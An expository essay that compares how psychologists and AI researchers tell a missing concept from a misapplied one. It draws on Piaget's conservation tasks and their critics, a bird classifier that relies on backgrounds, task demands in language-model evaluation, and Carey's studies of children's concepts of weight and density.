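# Telling a missing concept from a misapplied one in children and AI models

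## How one wrong answer can have several causes

The conservation-of-number task, which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget published in 1941, tests whether a young child understands that rearranging objects doesn't change how many there are. An experimenter lays out two rows of counters that match in number and length, and asks the child whether the rows have the same number. After the child says yes, the experimenter spreads out one row while the child watches, and asks again. Children under six or seven typically answer that the longer row has more.

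In the version that Piaget describes in *Genetic Psychology and Epistemology* (1953), the experimenter sets out six blue counters and asks a child of four or five to put down as many red ones. At first the child makes a red row of the same length, however many counters that takes. Later the child pairs each red counter with a blue one, but stops believing the numbers are equal as soon as someone stretches or squeezes one of the rows. Piaget found the same thing when children emptied a glass of beads into a taller, narrower one. Some said there were now more beads, because the level was higher, and some said there were fewer, because the glass was thinner. They knew that nobody had added or removed a bead, but when he asked where the extra ones had come from, they dodged the question.

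Psychologists have repeated these observations many times, and by 1983 nobody seriously doubted them. But *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts* (Gelman and Baillargeon, 1983) described the meaning of the failure as "very much at issue".

The question about the rows is about number, so number is the *target concept*. Length is a *proxy*, a nearby and more noticeable property that the child uses to answer instead. A learner that answers by a proxy, whether a four-year-old or an image-recognition program, may lack the target concept, or it may have the concept but answer by something else. We cannot tell which from the wrong answer, because at least five different states would produce it.

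### Five states that give the same answer

Piaget took the failure as evidence that children have no concept of number until about six, as Le Corre and Carey recount in *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations* (2008). He thought they lacked a logical ability called reversibility, which is understanding that pushing the counters back together would undo the change, so the number cannot have altered. He accepted that younger children recognise collections of up to five or six, but only as spatial patterns, as one knows the face of a die. A *missing concept*, in the strict sense, means that the learner has no internal state that tracks number in any context. That is a strong claim about a four-year-old, and later research cited in *How learning influences non-symbolic numerical processing* found that two-year-olds chose the more numerous row whatever its length.

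A child might instead have a *blended concept*, one concept where adults have two, such as a general sense of "how much" that covers both how many and how long. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) argue in *On differentiation* that children of about five to seven have such a concept for weight and density. Studies of infants give the idea some support for number and length. *How number-space relationships are assessed before formal schooling* describes experiments in which babies of eight and nine months got used to a pattern in one dimension, such as a rising sequence of quantities. After the experimenters switched to the other dimension, the babies still noticed when the pattern reversed. Either one blended magnitude or two separate ones with a strong link between them would explain this.

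A child may also distinguish number from length but believe that one is a reliable sign of the other. More objects usually do take up more space, as Poirel, Borst and colleagues point out in *Number Conservation is Related to Children's Prefrontal Inhibitory Control* (2012), and adults often judge queues this way. Smith and colleagues examined the same ambiguity for weight. Piaget and his collaborator Bärbel Inhelder had met children who thought that popcorn gets heavier when it pops because it gets bigger. A child could say this with no concept of weight, with a single concept that combines size and weight, or with two good concepts and a false rule connecting them. Piaget and Inhelder sometimes wrote as if size and weight were fused in the child's mind, and sometimes as if the child thought them proportional. Smith and colleagues object that these descriptions are incompatible, because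 only someone with separate concepts of size and weight can believe that the two are proportional.

A child could understand number and still answer by length. Houdé and Borst (2015) argue in *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* that infants already have some grasp of number, and that children later pick up a length-equals-number shortcut that they must learn to hold back. Length also interferes with adults, who certainly understand number. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported an experiment in which Gaelle Leroux and colleagues gave nine men a version of the task. The men took longer to answer when length was an unreliable guide.

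Poirel and colleagues looked for this holding back in children's brains. They scanned 16 children who passed the task, with a mean age of nine, and 12 who failed it, with a mean age of six. Outside the scanner, the children also named animals by their bodies while ignoring mismatched heads, such as a pig's head on a duck. Among the children who passed, those least slowed by the wrong heads had the strongest activation in a region of the right frontal lobe and insula that researchers associate with suppressing a response. The children who failed showed no such relation. This is modest support, because the groups were small and three years apart in age, and the key correlation (p = .03) was for one of ten regions. Since that correlation was among children who passed, it suggests that passing takes some suppression, but leaves open whether the children who fail have a concept of number and just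 don't suppress the shortcut.

Last, the child may have misunderstood the question or the scene. The child might think "more" means "longer", or take the repeated question as a hint that the first answer was wrong. In that case the answer is little evidence of what the child understands about number.

These states can also occur together. Poirel and colleagues note that Piaget himself thought children were using a length intuition, so the same child could easily have both a weak grasp of number and a strong habit of judging by length.

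### What it takes to have a concept

Some of the disagreement is about the word "concept". For Piaget, knowing that rearranging objects doesn't change their number was part of having the concept of number, so a child who fails the task lacks the concept more or less by definition. A weaker working definition, which is easier to test, is that a learner *has* a concept when some internal state tracks the property across varied contexts and can guide some of the learner's behaviour.

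To track number, the state has to change when the number changes and stay the same when only the length, colour or wording changes. The requirement for varied contexts rules out a state that follows number only when number and length change together. The requirement about behaviour is needed because a system can contain information about number without having the concept. A digital photograph of two rows of counters contains enough information to work out how many there are, but we wouldn't say the camera has a concept of number.

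A concept is *misapplied* when the learner has it, in this sense, but answers using a proxy in the context at hand. This includes the child who trusts length and the child who knows length is misleading but can't help using it, but not the child who misheard the question and may have correctly answered a different one. Whether the internal state exists and whether it controls a given answer are separate questions, and later sections describe tests for each.

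Smith and colleagues reason that a learner who lacks a concept should not apply even part of it in any context. One success that really uses the concept is therefore strong evidence that it is not missing, while many failures on a single task are only weak evidence that it is. But a learner can also succeed without using the concept. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) retells the story of rats that learned to run a maze, apparently by telling subtle shades of colour apart, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent skill disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

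### Neural networks, and a bird classifier that goes by the background

The same puzzle arises for *neural networks*, the kind of program behind most current AI. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, such as turning negative sums into zero:

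a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is one more adjustable number and f is the fixed rule. The network's *activations* for an image are the numbers a that all its units compute. The last layer turns activations into a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

During *training*, a program feeds labelled examples to the network, measures how far its scores are from the right labels (the "loss"), and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times. The standard goal, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues explain in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), is a low average loss over the training examples. As the weights change, some patterns of activations come to track properties of the input, such as the shape of a beak or a stretch of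 water. These patterns are called *learned features*. Nobody chooses which properties the network tracks, and it can come to track anything in the image that helps reduce the average loss.

Sagawa and colleagues made a set of pictures called Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of land or water. They trained networks to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. Only 184 show a landbird on water, and 56 show a waterbird on land. A rule that ignored the bird and used only the background would therefore label 95% of the training images correctly.

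With standard training, the network was right on 97.3% of test images on average, but on only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 unusual ones. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, got 93.6% overall and 74.9% on the worst combination with the same kind of training. When they left the 240 mismatched images out of training, accuracy on the worst combination fell to 33.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so a score that far below it means something is steering the network to the wrong label, much as length steers the child.

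A network that confuses waterbirds with landbirds may not have learned the difference, or it may have learned it but rely on the background instead. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on images of these birds against land and water backgrounds, then tested them on the same birds against plain grey. Worst-case accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background in training, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey did slightly better, at 95.5%, so the other networks had already learned the features of the birds.

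Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a whole picture is close to a simple sum:

score(picture) ≈ score(bird alone) + score

When a network classifies a photograph of a waterbird on land, the bird counts towards "waterbird" and the trees behind it count towards "landbird", and the network gives the answer with the larger total. A wrong answer here is a misapplied concept by the working definition. However, the networks had already trained on a large general collection of photographs, so their bird features may have come from that earlier training. The two ways a child can misapply number are also hard to tell apart here. A heavy weight on the background looks like a belief, because it reflects the fact that backgrounds predicted labels in training, but it also overrides the bird.

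### Why the cause matters

A missing concept has to be learned, while correcting a misapplied one means changing what controls the answer. Someone who confuses the two will drill counting into a child who can already tell which row has more, or tell a child to ignore the length of the rows when the child has nothing else to go by.

Houdé and Borst describe an experiment with adults that compared two remedies for a reasoning error. Participants had to find a pair of shapes that broke a rule: if the left-hand shape is not a red square, the right-hand shape must be a yellow circle. Most people pick a red square and a yellow circle, the shapes the rule mentions. One correct answer is a blue diamond and a green square. One group used a different puzzle to practise resisting the pull of the named shapes, while another group had the logic explained to them. Only the first group overcame the error.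 Houdé and Borst conclude that the participants had never lacked the logic. That may be right, but in the brain-imaging part of this work the resistance training also included emotional warnings that the logic lesson did not, so the two lessons differed in more than their subject.

Because the bird classifier had misapplied what it learned, Kirichenko and colleagues could repair it by retraining only the last layer and leaving the learned features alone. More recent methods also work in the hardest case, where background and label match in every training image, and the one in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) keeps worst-case accuracy above 90%. Telling a model to ignore the background may not be enough. When Roder and Schweighofer gave that instruction to Qwen3-VL, a general model that handles images and text, it still got only 70.6% on its worst combination of bird and background,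 against 86.5% overall. Some of those errors may come from birds that are hard to classify against any background.

The table shows how a child in each state should do on the counter task. On ordinary items the longer row has more counters, so a child in any of the states should answer correctly, and these items can't tell the states apart. On *conflict items* the longer row does not have more counters. Easier versions use fewer counters, plainer questions or a less striking difference in length. Brief training means a few trials with feedback, or a warning that length can mislead.

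The predictions are for pure cases, and the last two columns should be interpreted with care. An easier version may be easier because it allows the use of another proxy, like the smell of the paint. A child who improves after brief training may have learned something new during it.

| State | Ordinary items | Conflict items | Easier versions | Brief training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number is missing | Right, by way of length | Wrong, in favour of the longer row | Still wrong wherever length and number disagree | Little gain, or gain only on the trained items |
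| Number and length are blended | Right | Errors both ways: length distorts answers about number, and number distorts answers about length | Errors persist in both directions | Little gain until the child separates the two |
| Child has both and believes length indicates number | Right | Wrong about number when judging by length, right about length | Right when the child can see the number directly | Quick gain once examples show that length misleads, with improvement on untrained tasks |
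| Child has both and length decides anyway | Right | Wrong or slow, more so when the difference in length is striking | Right when length is less noticeable | Quick gain from practice in resisting length, little from lessons about number |
| Child misread the question or scene | Usually right | Wrong, but often right for the question the child heard | Right when the wording and setting are clear | Right after a clarification, with no teaching about number |

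## Changing the task: Piaget's conservation tests and their critics

A child who fails the counter task for some reason other than lacking the concept of number should pass once that reason is removed. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have tested this by keeping Piaget's question about number, changing one other part of the task, and comparing the children's answers with those of similar children who do the standard version.

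The critics usually change a *task demand*, a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, give an example from arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning a sum into a word problem adds a demand on reading. Hu and Frank admit that psychology has no precise definition of a task demand. This matters for conservation because Piaget thought that understanding number included not being misled by a change in length, so he could object that a task without that difficulty tests something else.

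### Piaget's case that the concept is missing

Piaget thought that a child who fails the test *centres* on one dimension of the display, usually the length of the row and sometimes the spacing of the counters. On his account, the child lacks *operations*, which are mental actions that a person can also carry out in reverse. *Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* (Borst, Simon and colleagues, 2013) lists three ways he thought older children work out that the number is the same. They may reason that nobody has added or removed a counter (identity), that the longer row has wider gaps (compensation), or that anyone could undo the change (reversibility). A child who reasons in any of these ways does not need to count, because the number has to be the same whatever the rows look like.

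The details of the task make this a strong argument. The child has just agreed that the rows are equal, watches the whole change, and can see both rows while answering, so neither forgetting nor a poor view easily explains the mistake. The children in Piaget's bead experiment even knew the fact that settles the question but didn't draw the conclusion. Children also make a similar mistake about squashed clay, which involves no rows. A general inability to mentally reverse a change would explain all of these errors, whereas a habit of judging number by length would explain only the errors with counters.

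Piaget's account is weaker on where the concept of number comes from. He held that children build it from two other abilities, sorting things into classes and putting them in order, because counters must be alike to serve as units but distinct enough to count one after another. If so, children should not master number long before they master classes. In the usual test of classes, an experimenter shows a child ten daisies and two roses and asks whether there are more daisies or more flowers. Young children say daisies. Gelman and Baillargeon point out that the vast majority of children pass the counter task by six or seven but don't truly understand how one class includes another until nine or ten. Piaget later abandoned this account of number, though they add that his broader claim about operations could survive without it.

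The ages at which children pass different conservation tasks also pose a problem for Piaget. He reported that children don't conserve number before six or seven, mass before eight, or weight before ten. He expected such delays because he thought children apply a new ability to one context at a time. But if so, an eight-year-old who thinks squashing a ball of clay changes its weight can already reverse a change mentally, and just isn't doing so in this task. The same might be true of a four-year-old who fails the task with the counters.

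### The naughty teddy bear

In "Conservation accidents" (1974), James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson tried to remove a possible misunderstanding. When an adult deliberately rearranges a row and then repeats her question, a child might reasonably think she is asking about what she changed. McGarrigle and Donaldson therefore had a "naughty" teddy bear disturb the materials, apparently by accident. According to the study-notes site Vaia, they tested 80 children in Edinburgh, aged four to six, with counters and string. Children were more likely to answer correctly after the bear's accident than after a deliberate change.

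JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, describes how two laboratories at the University of Louisville ran a later version. The experimenter introduces the bear and explains that it sometimes escapes and ruins the game. She lays out four red and four blue counters in matching rows and asks whether one row has more or both have the same number. She then pushes one row together by hand for some children and makes the bear do it for the others, who put the bear back in its box. Then she asks again. In a second test, she or the bear pulls one of two ten-inch strings into a curve. The analysis leaves out children who got the opening question wrong, since they may not have been able to judge equality.

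The laboratories tested 20 children aged four to six. Those who watched the experimenter make the change answered correctly 12% of the time, and those who watched the bear make it answered correctly 62% of the time. Picking at random between one row, the other row and "the same" would give the right answer about a third of the time, so the children in the standard version weren't guessing. Something led them towards a wrong answer, and having the bear make the change removed much of that effect. Even with the bear, more than a third of the answers were wrong, and the exact percentages are unreliable with so few children.

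It is less clear what the children who saw the bear understood. On all these trials, the right answer after the change is the one the child has just given. A child who is watching the bear, or who thinks its mischief doesn't count, can be right every time by repeating "the same", without considering number. In their 1986 reply to McGarrigle and Donaldson, Chris Moore and Douglas Frye added trials on which the number of counters changed. On these trials, repeating the earlier answer is a mistake, and a child who follows number should notice the change whoever makes it. The original comparison therefore shows only that children's answers depend on who moves the counters. Showing that the bear uncovers a concept of number would also require the same children to notice when a counter disappears.

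Rochel Gelman had already used both kinds of change in her 1972 "magic" task, which Houdé and Borst (2014) describe in *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*. Children of three and four showed surprise when a set had gained or lost an item, but not when the same items were only further apart or closer together. This is better evidence of a concept of number, because a child who ignored every change would never be surprised, and a child who judged by length would be surprised when only the spacing changed. But the children could still have used the total amount of stuff on the table as a proxy for number, since removing an item reduces that too. Piaget could also have replied that noticing a missing item requires less understanding than knowing that spreading out a row *cannot* change its number.

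### Asking only once

Other researchers removed the repeated question instead of using the bear. Susan Rose and Marion Blank (1974) questioned six-year-olds only after the change, and the children were more likely to be right. Samuel and Bryant followed this up in 1984 with 252 children aged from five and a half to eight. ShortCutsTV's *Samuel & Bryant (1984)* (2017), a teaching guide to the experiment, describes three versions, each with counters, clay and liquid. Some children answered both before and after the change, as in Piaget's version, some watched the change and answered only afterwards, and others saw only the final arrangement.

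Children generally did best when they watched the change and answered one question, and worst with Piaget's two questions. Those who saw only the final arrangement scored in between. They also answered one question, but they couldn't know that the quantities had started out equal. They did worse than the children who watched and answered once, which suggests that some of those children were reasoning from the equal start. Piaget thought young children couldn't make that inference. However, many of the children in this study were old enough to pass his version, so the result is better evidence about six- and seven-year-olds than about four-year-olds.

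Researchers still disagree about why the extra question leads children to make more errors. Samuel and Bryant thought that children take it as a sign that the experimenter wants a different answer. Porpodas (1987) suggested that the extra talk interferes with memory, so children can't carry over what they knew before the change. Baucal and Stepanovic (2006) tried to isolate the effect of repetition by pouring liquid back into the same glass. Nothing looked different afterwards, so only the repeated question could make a child change the answer. They expected each child to respond the same way to both this task and the standard one. The children didn't, but the researchers couldn't determine whether repeating the question was the cause.

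ShortCutsTV also cites a 2008 study by Zhang and colleagues, who recorded different brain waves in children who conserve and children who don't, and takes the difference as a sign that a misleading interview isn't the only cause of the failure. That doesn't follow, because a child who takes the question to be about length would probably have different brain activity from a child who takes it to be about number.

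The most convincing case of a misunderstanding comes from older participants. Patricia Greenfield (1966) tested Wolof adolescents in Senegal on the conservation of liquid, and they failed. Judith Irvine (1978) pointed out that outside school, Wolof people seldom ask questions they already know the answer to, so the adolescents may have looked for some other purpose behind the experimenter's question. When the task was presented as a language lesson about the meaning of words such as "more" and "the same", the responses showed that people understood conservation.

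### Holding back the rule that longer means more

The bear and the single question make the experimenter's meaning clearer, but one row is still longer than the other. Olivier Houdé and his colleagues think the main difficulty is holding back the rule that longer means more. They trace the rule partly to picture books that show one giraffe, then a longer line of two hippopotamuses, then an even longer line of three crocodiles. If they are right, the effort of holding back the rule should affect the response times of people who pass.

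Borst and colleagues timed 13 adults aged 20 to 31. Two rows of five to eight tokens, equal in number and length, appeared on a screen, and the adults pressed a button to say whether the numbers matched. Then the tokens in one row spread apart and the adults answered again. They took 1,204 milliseconds on average when the lengths matched and 1,396 when they didn't. This difference of about a fifth of a second is called an *interference cost*. It doesn't show that the adults were suppressing anything, since rows of different lengths might just be harder to compare.

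Houdé and Guichart (2001) designed a more specific test for children, based on an effect called *negative priming*. If people have just ignored or suppressed something, they are slower to use it straight afterwards. The test works as follows:

1. The child sees two rows with the same number of objects but different lengths. This is a conflict item, and to answer "the same" the child supposedly has to suppress the rule that longer means more.
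2. The next item has a longer row that really does contain more objects. Now the rule gives the right answer, so the child needs it back.
3. On comparison trials, the first item has one set of objects arranged vertically. Length is no guide here, so the child has to count, but there is no misleading answer to suppress. An ordinary item follows, as in step 2.
4. The experimenter compares response times on the ordinary items only.

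Children were slower on the ordinary items that followed a conflict item. Counting and judging a conflict item both require the child to do without the length rule and then return to it, so the extra delay after a conflict item suggests that the child had actively suppressed the rule. But a conflict item may also remind the child that length can mislead. The child might then check the number on the next item before trusting length again, which would take longer even without suppression.

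*Inhibitory control in number-conservation and class-inclusion tasks* reports a result that is harder to explain by caution, which should slow children down. If suppressing a misleading answer is a general skill, using it on one problem should make it easier to use on another. Ten-year-olds answered number-conservation items faster after a class-inclusion problem, the kind that asks about daisies and flowers, than after a problem with no misleading answer to suppress. Conservation problems also helped with class inclusion. A second experiment indicated that the benefit wasn't simply due to both tasks needing reversible operations, the explanation Piaget might have given.

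Houdé and Borst discuss the objection that children in the negative-priming test never see anyone stretch a row, so the test might measure something different from Piaget's task. The experiment with adults partly answers this, because the tokens moved on the screen and the slowdown still appeared. It also gave Piaget some support. The adults took about 76 milliseconds longer for each millimetre the tokens moved apart. Their times also rose with distance when they had to imagine squeezing a long row back to match a short one. Borst and colleagues conclude that people resist the length rule and then undo the stretch in their minds, much as Piaget described. But a longer row also makes the length rule harder to resist, which would slow people down even without any mental squeezing.

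All of these timings come from people who can pass a conflict item, so they can't show whether a child who fails has the concept. De Neys, Lubin and Houdé (2014), in *The Smart Nonconserver*, tested this more directly by giving preschoolers a standard conservation problem and a version in which length and number agreed, and asking how confident they were after each. Children who got the standard problem wrong were much less confident about it than about the easy version, while children who got it right showed no such drop. If length were all that mattered to the children who failed, they should have been equally sure both times, because one row was plainly longer. They seem to have sensed that their answer was doubtful. That doubt might have come from a sound concept of number that the length rule overrode, or from only the beginnings of one. Houdé and Borst themselves think that better suppression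 is necessary for conceptual development but probably not sufficient.

### Tasks that are too hard and tasks that are too easy

A hard task can hide a concept that the child has. Houdé and Borst warn against such false negatives and recommend a "presumption of rationality" towards people who fail. Susan Carey and her colleagues hold that success is stronger evidence for a capacity than failure is against it, which leads to similar advice. Success across varied items requires the child to get several things right, and an error in any one of them can cause failure.

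But any change that makes a task easier may also make the concept less necessary for solving it. A child who always says "the same" scores 100% on a conservation task in which the number never changes, but 50% if it changes on half the trials. A child who always picks the longer row scores zero when the rows are equal in number and 100% when the longer row always has more. An altered task gives good evidence of a concept when it removes a demand but still includes items on which each likely proxy for the concept would give the wrong answer. Gelman's magic task comes closer to meeting this standard than the bear task does.

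### Language models that know more than they answer

Hu and Frank applied the idea of task demands to *language models*, neural networks that take in text and compute a probability for each word, or part of a word, that might come next. Researchers can ask the model a question or, unlike with children, skip the question and look at the probabilities.

Suppose we want to know whether a model distinguishes "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Hu and Frank's less demanding test counts the model as right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Their more demanding test presents both sentences, asks which is more grammatical, and checks whether the model favours "1" or "2" as its reply. They ran this test with the sentences in both orders, so that a preference for one number couldn't improve the model's score. Both tests depend on grammar,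 but the more demanding one also requires the model to interpret an instruction and match a number to a sentence.

They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose between fixed answers, where its choice was the answer it gave the higher probability. In one kind, the model had to continue a pattern of digits. The other kind was trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the answer that comes to mind.

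Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. For most of the tasks they measured the *demand gap* as a difference in log odds:

demand gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of items the model gets right on the less demanding test, and p₂ is its share on the more demanding one. A model that scores 80% and 50% has a gap of about 1.4, while one that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of about 0.7. For word prediction, the gap is the difference between the log probabilities the model gave the right word on the two tests.

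The gap tended to shrink as models grew. This relationship was statistically significant for digit patterns, word prediction and, narrowly, grammar (p = .046), but not for the trick questions. One family of models, Pythia, showed little change with size, perhaps because its developers had trained it on about a tenth as much text. Hu and Frank also tested ten saved versions of a single model from different points in its training. On digit patterns and word prediction, the ability appeared earlier in training on the less demanding test. When asked which sentence was grammatical, models in the Pythia and OLMo families did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who used only that test might have concluded that these models had learned no grammar.

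These results are now mostly of historical interest as measurements. The models date from 2024 or before, and none had the further training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions. That training should make questions less of an obstacle. It is also hard to say in advance which format is more demanding. Hu and Frank classed a test as less demanding if it matched what the model does in training or limited the possible answers, a notion they call informal. West and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for fixed answers, with models doing better at writing an answer than at choosing one. Hu and Frank suggest that this is because the wrong options in that study were deliberately tempting.

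The trick questions also show how a less demanding test can give too much credit. Larger models gave the tempting wrong answer, such as $3 for the coat, a much higher probability than the correct one. Small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, so the test counted them as right. But they gave much higher probabilities to odd answers that were neither correct nor tempting, which suggests that they hadn't solved the problem and just hadn't learned the tempting mistake.

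## Error patterns across tasks: Carey's work on weight, density and number

The critics of Piaget's conservation tests changed one part of a task to see whether more children would pass. In their study of weight, Smith and colleagues instead gave each child a whole set of tasks and looked at which items the child got wrong, because a child who lacks a concept should make different errors from one who has it and doesn't use it. Susan Carey, one of the three psychologists who ran the study, later made the study part of a general theory of how children acquire concepts.

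### Three explanations of one mistake

Piaget and Inhelder asked children to make a clay ball that weighed the same as a wax ball. Young children made it the same size, although clay is denser than wax, so the ball should have been smaller. Like the belief that popcorn gets heavier when it pops, this mistake could come from a missing concept of weight, a blended concept of size and weight, or good concepts of both with a false belief connecting them.

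These explanations lead to different predictions about other tasks. If the child has no concept of weight, they should go by size in every task, even while holding a heavy object in one hand and a light one in the other. If the child blends size and weight into one concept, each should distort answers about the other, even in very simple tasks. If the child has both concepts and a false belief, they should answer correctly about size, and also about weight when they can feel the objects. They should make mistakes mainly when they have to work out the weight from something else.

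The clay ball is a task of that last kind, since getting it right requires knowing that clay is denser than wax. Piaget and Inhelder also gave an example of weight distorting an answer about size. They asked children how high the water in a container would rise when various objects were put in, and the children based their answers on the objects' weight. But a child who understands size may still have a false belief about what makes water rise.

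Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, describes the same problem in the history of physics. In the 17th century, the Academy of Florence made the first systematic studies of heat, and its members wrote about a single quantity, "degree of heat". Physicists now distinguish temperature from amount of heat. If you mix a cup of water at 80°F with a cup at 100°F, the amounts of heat add up, but the temperatures average to 90°F.

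Using one term for heat and temperature doesn't prove that the Florentines had a single concept covering both. They might have had no concept of an amount of heat, or thought that heat and temperature always rise together and used one as a stand-in for the other. Carey and Wiser concluded from the Florentines' usage that the concept was blended. "Degree of heat" sometimes referred to temperature and sometimes to amount of heat, and the Florentines never measured the two separately or asked how one depends on the other. Joseph Black did both when he distinguished heat from temperature in the 18th century.

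### Children know size from weight

Smith and colleagues needed tasks that would reveal how children use a concept, because children don't leave records of their experiments. They tested 78 children from schools in and near Cambridge, Massachusetts: 18 each at ages three, four and five, 12 aged six or seven, and 12 aged eight or nine. Each child did two tasks each on size, weight and density. One task of each kind avoided the words "larger" and "heavier", and these tasks came first, so that a misunderstood word couldn't affect the answers.

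In the wordless size task, the child held a cube and predicted whether it would fit into a box and touch a penny at the bottom. In the wordless weight task, the child predicted whether the same cube would collapse a foam-rubber bridge and squash the toy alligator under it. The child then tested each prediction. Four of the eight cubes were conflict items. Two were small and heavy, made of steel and brass, and two were large and light, made of polystyrene foam and balsa wood. In the tasks with words, the child held two cylinders and said whether one was larger than the other or, in the weight version, heavier.

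The children made only 11 errors in 624 answers about the box. They made 13 in 702 answers about which cylinder was larger, and 12 of those were on conflict items, as we would expect if the children had a blended concept. But the errors about the box didn't follow this pattern, so Smith and colleagues think a few children understood "larger" loosely, much as they might understand "more".

Weight was harder, and only 31 of the 78 children made no mistakes about the bridge. They got 10% of the conflict items wrong and 14% of the others. For the cylinders, they got 14% of the conflict items wrong and 16% of the others. If size had been misleading the children, they should have made more mistakes on the conflict items.

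Most of the errors about the bridge were on two cubes, the heaviest-feeling of the light ones and the lightest-feeling of the heavy ones. A child who draws the line between "light" and "heavy" slightly too low or too high will get one of these wrong, but not both. Of the 38 children who made either error, only four made both. With the cylinders, 89% of the errors were judging two different weights to be the same, which suggests that the children weren't good at feeling small differences. No child confused size with weight on all four tasks.

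Smith and colleagues tested whether these same children made Piaget and Inhelder's mistake. The children saw a piece of steel or aluminium and had to say, without lifting the pieces, which of three pieces of the other metal weighed the same. Children aged three to seven chose the same-sized piece more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. They made similar errors with wax and clay.

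The children didn't seem to trust size much, though. At the start of the wax and clay task, the experimenter put out a large ball and a small one and asked whether one was heavier. 78% of the children wanted to lift the balls before answering, and only 13% made a prediction based on size. They apparently treated size as a rough guide to weight and relied on it when they had nothing better. So their mistake with the clay ball was to misapply the concept of weight, because they knew what weight was but used size as a proxy for it.

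### Weight and density

The results for density were different. Smith and colleagues counted a child as understanding density if the child could tell that steel things are heavy *for their size*. The child didn't have to calculate anything. Someone could blend this idea with weight because calling something heavy always involves a comparison. A telephone can be heavy for a telephone, and a bag can be heavy for a child. A young child could have one concept of heaviness that covers both "heavy" and "heavy for its size", and use whichever comparison the situation brings to mind.

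A child with no concept of density should therefore never adjust for size on any task. A child with a blended concept should adjust only some of the time, whether the question is about weight or density.

In the main task, children sorted blocks into a steel family and an aluminium family. The experimenter first gave each child pairs of same-sized pieces, named the metals, and corrected mistakes until the child could sort the practice pieces. The experimenter then presented ten new blocks one at a time, wrapped in yellow paper that hid the metal. Four were conflict items, because the two smallest steel blocks (72 and 148 grams) weighed less than the two largest aluminium blocks (263 and 300 grams). These four blocks accounted for 85% of the sorting errors.

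Smith and colleagues then classified each child's answers. The table gives the percentage of children at each age who showed each pattern.

| Age | Weight only | Mixed | Density | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| 4 | 61% | 33% | 0% | 6% |
| 5 | 28% | 50% | 22% | 0% |
| 6–7 | 0% | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| 8–9 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |

The number of correct answers wasn't enough for this classification. A child who puts every block up to 300 grams in the aluminium family and everything heavier in the steel family will get two of the four conflict items right without any idea of density. Smith and colleagues therefore ordered the blocks by how heavy they felt to adults. If a single cut-off in that order could explain all of a child's answers, they classified the pattern as weight only. They called a pattern mixed when no cut-off fitted and the child got at least one conflict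 item right and at least one wrong. One such child put the 72-gram steel block in the steel family but three blocks that felt heavier in the aluminium family, so the child must have allowed for how small the steel block was. Yet the same child put the 300-gram aluminium block in the steel family.

Carelessness could also produce a mixed pattern, so Smith and colleagues checked the order in which the blocks had come up. Judging a small steel block is much easier straight after a small aluminium one, because the child can feel that it's no bigger but a lot heavier. When children with mixed patterns sorted a conflict item correctly, a helpful comparison of this kind had come 1.8 blocks earlier on average, compared with 3.1 blocks when they sorted one wrongly. For children who went by weight alone, the averages were almost the same, at 2.4 and 2.5. This suggests that the children with mixed patterns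 were making some use of weight relative to size, while the others apparently weren't.

This check is better at ruling out carelessness than at ruling out the possibility that children understand density but have trouble applying the concept. To test that possibility, Smith and colleagues used a task in which children could see the materials. Each child first compared cylinders of the same size made of wood, aluminium and brass. The child then held two uncovered cylinders made of these materials and said whether one was made of "a heavier kind of stuff". A child who understood density but had trouble feeling it should have found this easier than choosing between two covered blocks. Among the oldest children, nine of the 12 made no mistakes with the visible materials, compared with four of the 12 with the covered blocks. The younger children did no better when they could see the materials.

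Children who blend weight and density into one concept should also make errors about weight, and some did. When the larger cylinder was heavier but made of less dense material, children sometimes said that the smaller one was heavier. Eleven children made errors on the weight questions in a pattern that suggested they were confusing weight with density. Eight of them had also seemed to have a blended concept on the density tasks. Seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session, so they may still have been thinking of "heavy for its size".

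That is a small number of children, and the *size-weight illusion* could also explain their choices. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier. This illusion affected many of the children elsewhere in the study, and it could lead a child with a sound concept of weight to choose the small, dense cylinder. The adults who judged the same pairs should have felt the illusion too, and they didn't find these pairs especially close in weight. But children are worse at feeling differences in weight and might be easier to fool.

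Across the density tasks, Smith and colleagues judged that 15 of the 18 five-year-olds and nine of the 12 six- and seven-year-olds had a concept that blended weight and density. Half of the three- and four-year-olds showed no sign of a density concept. That fits a missing concept, although three tasks can't cover every context in which a concept might appear. Eight of the 12 oldest children distinguished weight from density.

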